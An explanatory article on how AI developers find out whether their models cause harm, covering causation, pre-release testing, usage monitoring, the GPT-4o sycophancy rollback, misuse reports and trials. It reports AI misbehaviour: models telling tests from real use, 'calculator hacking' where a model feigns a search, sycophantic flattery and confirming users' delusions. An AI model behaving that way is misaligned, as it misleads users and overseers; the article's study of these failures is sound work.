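# How AI developers learn whether their actions caused harm

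## What it takes to show that an AI release caused harm

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs learn from very large collections of text and other data, then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A model affects many people besides those who pay for it. For example, a recruiter's software may use one to reject a job applicant who never hears that AI had a part in the decision. *Downstream harm* is harm to people, organisations or society that results from a developer releasing a model, making a public statement or putting a system to work itself (a deployment).

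Drug makers face a similar problem, but they have much older tools for it and far more information to work with than AI developers do. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration tracks a drug's effects across the population and links them to what individual doctors observe.

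### From the release to the outcome

Several other parties usually stand between a developer's decision and a person's injury. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) lists them in order. A *host* runs the model on its servers, an *application provider* builds a product around it, a *user* works with the product, and *affected people* live with the results, whether or not they used it. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by developing, hosting and selling ChatGPT. In other cases, different companies fill them. For example, Microsoft hosts Mistral's model Mistral Large, and other companies build applications on it.

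Each party can change the outcome. The application provider writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to tools such as a web browser and chooses its audience. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only inside a particular *agent* (a system that takes actions as well as answering), with its own tools and surroundings. The user then decides whether to believe the answer and what to do about it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes the typical bad outcome as a mixture of human tendencies, a system failure and somebody else's poor oversight. So a release can be a cause of harm without being the only or largest cause.

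The chain between a developer and a harm can be shorter when the developer runs its own agent. If that agent damages another organisation's computers, there may be no application provider or customer in between. A public statement can cause harm without anyone using a model. If a chief executive forecasts that AI will soon replace programmers, and a firm then cancels its graduate hiring, no server will have recorded whether the forecast influenced the decision.

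The people harmed by an AI release are often not its users. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares two events from November 2024 involving Google. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The student could show people the conversation, while the outlets could see that their traffic had fallen but had to infer why.

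### Four questions about an alleged harm

Arguments about whether AI hurt someone tend to run together four questions that need different evidence:

1. *Occurrence*: did harm happen?
2. *Involvement*: did an AI system play a part, and which one?
3. *Counterfactual*: would it have happened anyway?
4. *Frequency*: how common is it?

It is easy to show that harm occurred when the harm is a death or a stolen database. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use contributed to harm or breached a set limit, though laws and databases define the term differently. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and a pharmacist notices in time. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,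 2026) found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. Diffuse harm is even harder to establish. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, discusses harm that falls on thousands of people but cannot be observed in any one of them. For example, a chatbot that left each of a million users slightly lonelier might never produce an incident.

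Tracing can show that an AI system was involved in an event, but not that it caused the harm. Vaccine safety has a term for such cases. *Sudden Sensorineural Hearing Loss after COVID-19 Vaccination* explains that an *adverse event following immunisation* is any unwelcome medical occurrence after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is the same kind of event. The transcript can prove that the conversations took place and what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened if the person had never used it.

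That other history is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the developer had acted differently. It depends on which alternative is considered. If the company had withheld its model, the user might have asked a rival's chatbot the same question, used a search engine, or asked nobody. An engineer deciding whether to withdraw an update wants to compare the new version with the old one, while a legislator considering a ban wants to compare chatbots with no chatbots. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the chatbot caused a particular death.

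*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for US judges, separates general causation (whether an agent can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused the disease in a particular person). Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses the general question. A plaintiff suing over one death must show both kinds of causation, while a developer choosing how to change a product can often act on evidence of general causation alone.

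Judging whether an event is unusually frequent among a product's users requires a *base rate*, which is how common the event is in a population. Any company with hundreds of millions of users will have thousands who die in a given week, whatever its product does. Even a large number of cases is weak evidence that the product caused harm until someone knows how many to expect without it.

### Who holds the information

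Stein and colleagues divide post-release information into three kinds: which applications and industries have adopted a model, how people use those applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Different parties hold each kind. The table extends their classification to hospitals and governments.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, known weaknesses, conversations in its own products | Use inside other companies' products; what users did next |
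| Cloud host | Volume of requests, which customers send them and from where | The purpose of a request; its outcome |
| Application provider | Users' requests, the tools in play, complaints | The developer's unpublished test failures; users' lives outside the app |
| User | What they wanted, what they did with the answer, how it turned out | Weaknesses known to the developer; whether others had the same trouble |
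| Hospital | Diagnoses, injuries, deaths | Whether the patient used AI, unless someone asks |
| Government | Health, death and employment statistics; reports that the law requires | Most companies' usage data |

Different organisations hold the evidence that an AI system was involved and the evidence that harm occurred. A developer may have a transcript and a hospital the diagnosis, with no lawful or practical way to join the two. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes this division in medicine, where developers monitor the system's performance for drift and the organisations that adopt it monitor its safety in use. It warns that keeping their data separate may limit monitoring across both. Privacy justifies some of this separation. Stein and colleagues note that if a developer asks users to donate their chat logs, those who know they are sharing are no longer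 a representative sample.

Commercial promises are also an obstacle, since business customers expect their suppliers not to look at their data. For an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, there may be no host to ask, because a person can run it on a home computer without the developer or anyone else receiving a record. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

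Even companies that own the whole chain often rely on people to report faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Those incidents were faults in the companies' own running services, where automatic monitors have much more data than they do about harm in a user's kitchen.

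### What testing before release can and cannot settle

Developers catch many problems by testing models before release, but these tests don't settle whether a release will cause harm. A test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, and models can often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of conversations and tasks into tests and real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

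The same paper describes one of the more serious attempts to get around the problem. The OpenAI team took real conversations with an older model and removed names and account details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team graded real traffic in the same way and compared the results. The team used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

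The forecasts got the direction of change right 92 per cent of the time for categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, they were not measurably better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

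Simulations are also too small to catch rare failures reliably. If something goes badly wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing an example, while a service that handles a billion conversations will produce about a hundred. Even a perfect forecast would describe only what the model writes, and no test before release can observe what then happens to the people who read it.

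On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Its release process included no test for sycophancy. By 27 April the problem was clear to staff, and the next day they began restoring the old version.

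The *detection lag* is the time between a harmful event and the developer's recognition of it. Here it was about three days, which is quick, but conditions were unusually favorable for detection because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations on the company's own product and users complained. OpenAI's account also describes the model's manner and gives no figure for people harmed during those days, so the lag for any actual injury could be much longer.

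### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are made up, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and it harms 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people, in a way that leaves signs in their conversations. The developer has an automatic detector that flags 90 per cent of the people harmed and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The detector correctly flags 90,000 people and misses 10,000, but it also flags almost 10 million people who were not harmed. Of its roughly 10.1 million alarms, about one in 112 is genuine. Anyone who counted every alarm as a case would conclude that the chatbot harms 1 user in 100, about 100 times the true rate.

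A developer that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, that is (1.0089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 0.98% of unaffected users and the developer believes the figure is 1%, the formula gives a negative number of victims. Staff could instead read a random thousand alarms, of which about nine would be genuine. They would learn something about the people flagged, but nothing about the 10,000 whom the detector missed. The example also leaves out a weakness of real detectors, which is that the patterns they pick up describe the AI's behaviour. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) stresses this about its own patterns. Finding out which patterns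 predict harm requires a separate study that follows users over time.

For the second example, suppose that over a year 12 in every 10,000 users develop some illness, compared with 10 in every 10,000 similar people who do not use the chatbot. Across a billion users, those two excess cases per 10,000 would add up to 200,000 extra illnesses. Yet nobody can tell which cases are the extra ones, because all 12 patients used the chatbot and, on average, 10 of them would have fallen ill without it.

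If two of twelve cases are excess, it does not follow that there is a two-in-twelve chance that the chatbot caused any given patient's illness. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* treats that inference as a common fallacy. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred at all during the study without the exposure, from the wider group of cases in which the exposure played a causal part. Suppose chatbot use brought on a breakdown in March in someone who would otherwise have had one in October. That person counts as a case over the full year either way, so comparing totals misses the chatbot's part in the March breakdown. If the product also prevents some illness, the two excess cases could be the net result of five caused and three averted.

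Comparing illness among chatbot users and non-users can mislead. With 10,000 people in each group, 12 cases among users against 10 among non-users could easily be chance. Chance becomes a poor explanation for a difference of that proportion only with something like a million people in each group, and 1,200 cases against 1,000. The groups must also be comparable. If people who are already unwell turn to chatbots more than others do, users will show more illness even if the chatbot is harmless.

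### Which evidence bears on which question

Reports of *occurrence* come largely from outside the company, through complaints, lawsuits, incident databases and the reports that some laws now require. A developer's own usage records are most useful for showing *involvement*, as are forensic investigations that trace an agent's actions command by command. Auditors and embedded assessors (outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer) can check the company's conclusions from such records, and whistleblowers can reveal what it left out.

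Trials and population records provide the main evidence on the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened to groups without the release. Population records also supply base rates. Usage records help establish *frequency* by showing how often a model behaves in a certain way, and mandatory reports can add a count of the most severe events if companies comply.

When a release or public statement influences rivals, buyers or lawmakers, dated documents can often show that something changed, but it is harder to show what would have happened otherwise. With classified use and rival programmes, governments may hold the only evidence of whether harm occurred and whether the release played a part, and the developer may see none of it.

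## What developers learn from their own records of use

*Usage monitoring* is a developer's analysis of the requests and outputs that pass through its own service. It is usually the fastest way for a company to find evidence of harm that shows up in conversation, because the records exist from the first hour of a release. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes why these records were hard to read at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Users send millions of messages a day, many contain personal or business secrets, and some would distress the staff who had to read them. Companies also have a commercial reason not to share what they learn, since rivals could use the data to find out who their customers are. Almost all the numbers in this section are ones that companies chose to publish about themselves.

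### From traffic to evidence

A developer can measure how often a behaviour appears in its records by using a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier is now often a language model. Staff define the behaviour, perhaps with levels from none to severe, and the model assigns a level to each conversation in a sample. The result is a rate, such as 5 conversations in 10,000. This only works for harms that somebody has already defined.

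Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. A model first answers a question about each sampled conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the answers. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary. The system then sorts the groups, which may number in the thousands, into broader categories that an analyst can browse on a map. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so money isn't the main obstacle to this kind of analysis.

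To test the method, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise harm. Artificial conversations are also probably tidier than real ones.

When a group of conversations looks suspicious, people investigate it. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations, spread over many accounts, that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. A few authorised members of the company's safety staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, accounts using the same complicated prompt turned out to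 be part of a coordinated effort to get Claude to produce sexual role-play. Anthropic says it does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

Clio can also expose mistakes in the company's other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with how often the safety classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). The disagreements showed that the classifiers had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and also job applications, apparently because CVs contain many personal details. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, they flagged 60 per cent. The team openly treated the scoring model's opinion as the truth, so the comparison would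 not reveal a mistake that both kinds of model share.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The most widely applicable figures on users' mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Staff wrote detailed guides to recognizing worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review the guides, and estimated how often such conversations occur in real traffic. The last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

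| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The columns aren't quite comparable for suicide, because the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implicit ones.

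OpenAI published no error rates for its detectors. It warned that small differences in measurement can change the results a great deal, and that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, about five in seven of the people in the first row would be false alarms, unless OpenAI had already corrected for them. The post's agreement figure of 71 to 77 per cent measures how often clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply from the model was acceptable, not how accurate the detectors were.

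The evidence about replies is stronger. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that, in real traffic, replies that fell short of its guides had dropped by 65 per cent both in conversations involving psychosis and in those involving suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those involving emotional reliance.

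OpenAI's automatic tests showed much larger gains, with compliance on mental health conversations rising from 27 to 92 per cent between two versions of GPT-5. That comparison overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that staff built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. An old model will score poorly on a test made from its own failures, and some of those failures would disappear on a second attempt even if the model had not changed.

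These figures don't measure harm. A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal plans may have had them for years, and the conversation may leave that person better or worse off. The figures do show that OpenAI's replies reach a very large number of people in danger, which is reason enough to improve those replies. They are less useful for following a trend, because OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions and methods and says that later estimates may not be comparable.

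### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure harm more directly. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways they would not otherwise have chosen, which they call *disempowerment*. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have that effect.

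The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with no plausible bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of disempowerment. It also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment worse, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI. The team then used Clio's methods to group descriptions of the conversations and summarise the groups.

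About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. In a typical severe case, a user suspected relatives or government agents of organised stalking, and Claude declared the evidence "CONFIRMED" as the story grew more elaborate. The AI rarely invented false claims outright; most often, it agreed with what the user already believed. Moderate or severe potential of any kind reached about 8 per cent in conversations on relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1 per cent in software development, which made up around 40 per cent of traffic. An average over all conversations therefore understates the rate in topics such as relationships.

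The team also used classifiers to look for signs that the potential had been realised. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent, people regretted an action. Some of these people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and came back to say "it wasn't me." Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. The team treats these rates as probable lower bounds because the records don't capture people who never return to complain.

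The validation is weaker than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe cases. Nearly 5 per cent of ratings could still be off by more than one level, while the severe cases the study counted make up less than 0.1 per cent of conversations. The paper's narrow confidence intervals (0.045 to 0.052 per cent for false beliefs acted on) account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. The study may also have missed cases, since the first filter dropped roughly one in ten of the conversations it should have kept.

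Such errors probably distort the differences between topics less than the absolute rates, although a classifier might also make more mistakes on emotional conversations. The researchers present the results as a broad picture rather than a precise count. They published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on the same transcripts.

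Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so to study trends over time the team used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. In more than 500,000 of these, from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took months, and it also occurred within individual topics. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group may have started leaving ratings. The team could not separate these explanations with the data it had, so the study does not show that the new models caused the rise.

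Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the classifier had flagged for disempowerment, and to conversations where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings fell well below average only where the markers included regret over an action or a judgment. A thumbs-down is therefore a decent signal of harm only when the user has noticed the harm.

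### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI had already run into this problem in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. It later explained what had made the update sycophantic and why its own data had been misleading.

Chatbots are trained partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who tend to rate agreement highly. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations, which seemed to make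 the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

Before release, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Because the second group provides a counterfactual, this is in principle the best evidence a developer can produce about the effect of a change. But it can only detect effects on whatever the developer measures. OpenAI measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and by those measures people liked the new model. One of these measures, thumbs-up ratings, had also been used to train the model, so the test could not have given much independent warning.

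The only contrary evidence came from staff who had spent time talking to the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The testers didn't report sycophancy as such, and some were more worried about a change of tone and style. OpenAI relied on its good numbers despite this vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." On a personal blog, the programmer Willison (2025) picked this out as the biggest mistake. It is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because testers presumably have vague misgivings about plenty of harmless updates, and OpenAI has not said how often their unease has proved right.

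Staff spent the weekend after the rollout watching early usage and feedback, while people posted examples of the model's behavior online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and that the volume of public complaints about the same fault got OpenAI's attention. Users' written descriptions exposed a problem that their ratings had helped to create. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours.

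In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish known limitations even for small updates. By October 2025 OpenAI had added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

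This remains the clearest case of a feedback signal that rewarded the harm. It came to light quickly partly because the flattery affected almost everybody and some examples were funny or alarming enough to spread. Dai and colleagues point out that a fault confined to a small group of users, or one too dull to post about, might have continued unnoticed. Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest that ratings would not have revealed it either. Their experiment on a *preference model*, the kind of program that developers use to score answers during training, suggests a milder risk at Anthropic. On 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude, selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Anthropic's training did not encourage the harm, as raw ratings would have, but it did not reliably discourage it either.

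### Misuse and threat reports

The users in those studies were mostly acting in good faith. Developers publish separate threat reports about people who set out to do harm with a model. An investigator starts with a lead, such as a suspicious group of conversations or a batch of odd social media posts, and looks for other accounts that the same people control. The company then bans the accounts, may pass information to governments and other firms, and describes the case in a public report.

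Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud, influence operations, and work on biological and conventional weapons. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, highlighted an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. Anthropic's records can show what Claude supplied in a case like that, but someone would need military intelligence to determine whether an attack followed and whether it would have gone differently without Claude.

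Anthropic says the cases in its report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. The report is therefore useful for learning what misuse is possible but nearly useless for estimating how common it is. Only one case involved the company's strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and it was illicit *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's answers. This may be because the safeguards on those models worked, because fewer criminals had access, or because those with access were better at hiding. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and the same is true of account investigations.

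OpenAI's recent reports concentrate on propaganda and include more about what happened outside the chatbot. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of probably Chinese accounts that the company banned. One group generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August 2026, describes how investigators looking into some AI-generated posts found a supposed expert institute in Israel. Its website had copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

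OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents. They also hired local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) notes that much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research. Closing the accounts would have removed ChatGPT, one of several tools the operators used, but left the centre, its staff and its website in place.

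Google has a wider view because its Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers in general, not just users of its model, Gemini. In September 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported the group's finding that both criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompting to teams of AI agents that work on their own. It covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. An investigator who starts from the attack can find AI use that no developer would find in its own logs, although the traces left on a victim's computer may not show which model was used.

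### What the records leave out

Usage monitoring requires a hosted service, and an open-weight model may not have one. Its developer may know how many times people downloaded it, but not how many copies they made, what they ask it, or whether they removed its safeguards. Companies that host such a model for others could monitor their own traffic, but a serious attacker doesn't have to use those companies.

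Public collections of chats are a poor substitute for a developer's own records. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's traffic with two of them, WildChat and a set from the research group LMSYS. Coding was common in all three, but WildChat had many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS users spent more of their time testing what models could do and what they would refuse. An estimate of how people use an open-weight model could therefore be badly wrong if it relied on either collection. Public records of misuse are also a poor basis for comparing developers, because a company that monitors its service and publishes its findings builds up a long record, while one that only releases weights has none, however much harm its models do.

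Even a developer that hosts its own model cannot examine all of its traffic. The published Clio research left out business customers. Anthropic's safety staff run Clio on some of the traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software, but they exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data. Those contracts may well cover hospitals, banks or law firms, where a wrong answer could seriously harm someone outside the conversation. The developer would then learn of the harm only if the customer noticed and reported it.

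Misuse can also be spread across several companies' models so that no one company sees enough to recognize it. A fraudster might use one model to write a letter, a second to translate it and a third to build the website, and each request would look ordinary. Clio's developers acknowledge that they could miss this. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose watching for patterns across many outputs instead of judging single conversations. These patterns include sudden jumps in volume, the same structure reappearing in unrelated places, invented personas that persist, and similar material turning up on several platforms. The list is sensible, but they have not tested it. For privacy reasons, they also rule out tracking individual users, so it would be harder to establish that two suspicious patterns have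 the same author.

The most important gap in these records is what happens after a conversation ends. Clio analyses only conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so a person who became a little more dependent on Claude every week for a year would appear as fifty unremarkable conversations. A developer can see what the model advised somebody who asked whether to leave a marriage, but not whether the person left or was glad of it five years later.

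### The privacy objection

A company could narrow several of these gaps by keeping more data for longer and by linking each person's conversations. But people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many would regard analysis of those conversations as surveillance even if no human read them. Skumanich and Kim also worry that monitoring will turn into automatic punishment, and Clio's developers concede that a system like theirs could erode users' trust, or threaten civil liberties if misused.

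Anthropic replies that it can learn about its users as a group without learning about any individual. In Clio's research mode, a model omits private details when it summarises each conversation. The system then discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model omits private details again when it describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain any. When the team audited a run over 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the remaining groups. Their definition of private information includes anything that would identify a village of 100 people. The company also argues that the techniques are not new, that testing before release can't anticipate every danger, and that publishing the method lets outsiders judge it.

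The audit gives users some reassurance, but every safeguard except the minimum group size depends on a language model following instructions, and models may share the same blind spots. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be correlated across the stages. They also say that formal guarantees, such as *differential privacy* (a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about any one person), are difficult to apply to written summaries. Researchers have begun to test this weakness, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) focuses on extracting private information from such summaries. A summary can also reveal something sensitive about a whole community without exposing anyone in it.

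The reply also applies only to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. They need to do this because they can't ban an account without identifying it. To protect users, Anthropic restricts which employees may see the results and promises that a person will review the evidence before any ban. These protections are reasonable, but they depend on trust in the company.

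The privacy measures also limit what developers can learn. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size for a group. If a chatbot talked 20 people into stopping their heart medicine, those conversations could fall below the minimum and be left out of the research results. Clio's developers also say that it is not suited to finding rare but extreme events. To learn more about actual harm, Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users, following them across several conversations, and running randomised trials. A company can do these things openly with people who have agreed to take part. These volunteers may differ from other users, but the company could ask them what happened after their conversations.

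## Trials, surveys and population records

A developer that asks volunteers how they have been since they started using its chatbot learns about a part of their lives that its own records miss, but not how they would have been without the chatbot. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety as they used a chatbot designed for mental health. Within 10 weeks their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, a large drop. (The *standard deviation* measures how widely scores spread around the average.) But everyone in the pilot used the chatbot, and people often join such studies when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. A rise in scores would have been equally weak evidence against the chatbot.

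### What random assignment adds

In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers randomly assign people to get either a product or something else. The groups then start out alike on average, both in traits the researchers measured, such as age, and in those they didn't, such as whether someone is about to get divorced. This lets researchers use the comparison group's average as an estimate of the counterfactual. If the groups later differ by more than chance would usually produce, the product is the likely reason.

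Randomisation protects only comparisons between the groups that researchers assign at random. If they randomly assign people to a talking chatbot or a typing one but let them choose how long to chat, they can learn how talking compares with typing, but a comparison of heavy and light users is open to the same errors as a survey. Dropouts can also unbalance the groups, so careful researchers analyse everyone in their originally assigned group, including those who quit.

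### A month with a chatbot

In one of the better-known trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

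The differences between groups were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people with the neutral voice finished 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, and those with the expressive voice 0.03 points less. The larger difference is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in loneliness at the start, which was 0.77. People given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than those given a free choice, but also slightly less dependent. The analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which the voices increased, and adjusting for something that the treatment changed can distort a randomised comparison.

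The trial's more alarming result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the month. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain these changes, since no group went without a chatbot. The trial therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it.

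The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford ran a larger trial that varied how friendly the model was (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted the internal calculations of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, and to discussing either emotional matters or politics. Participants talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

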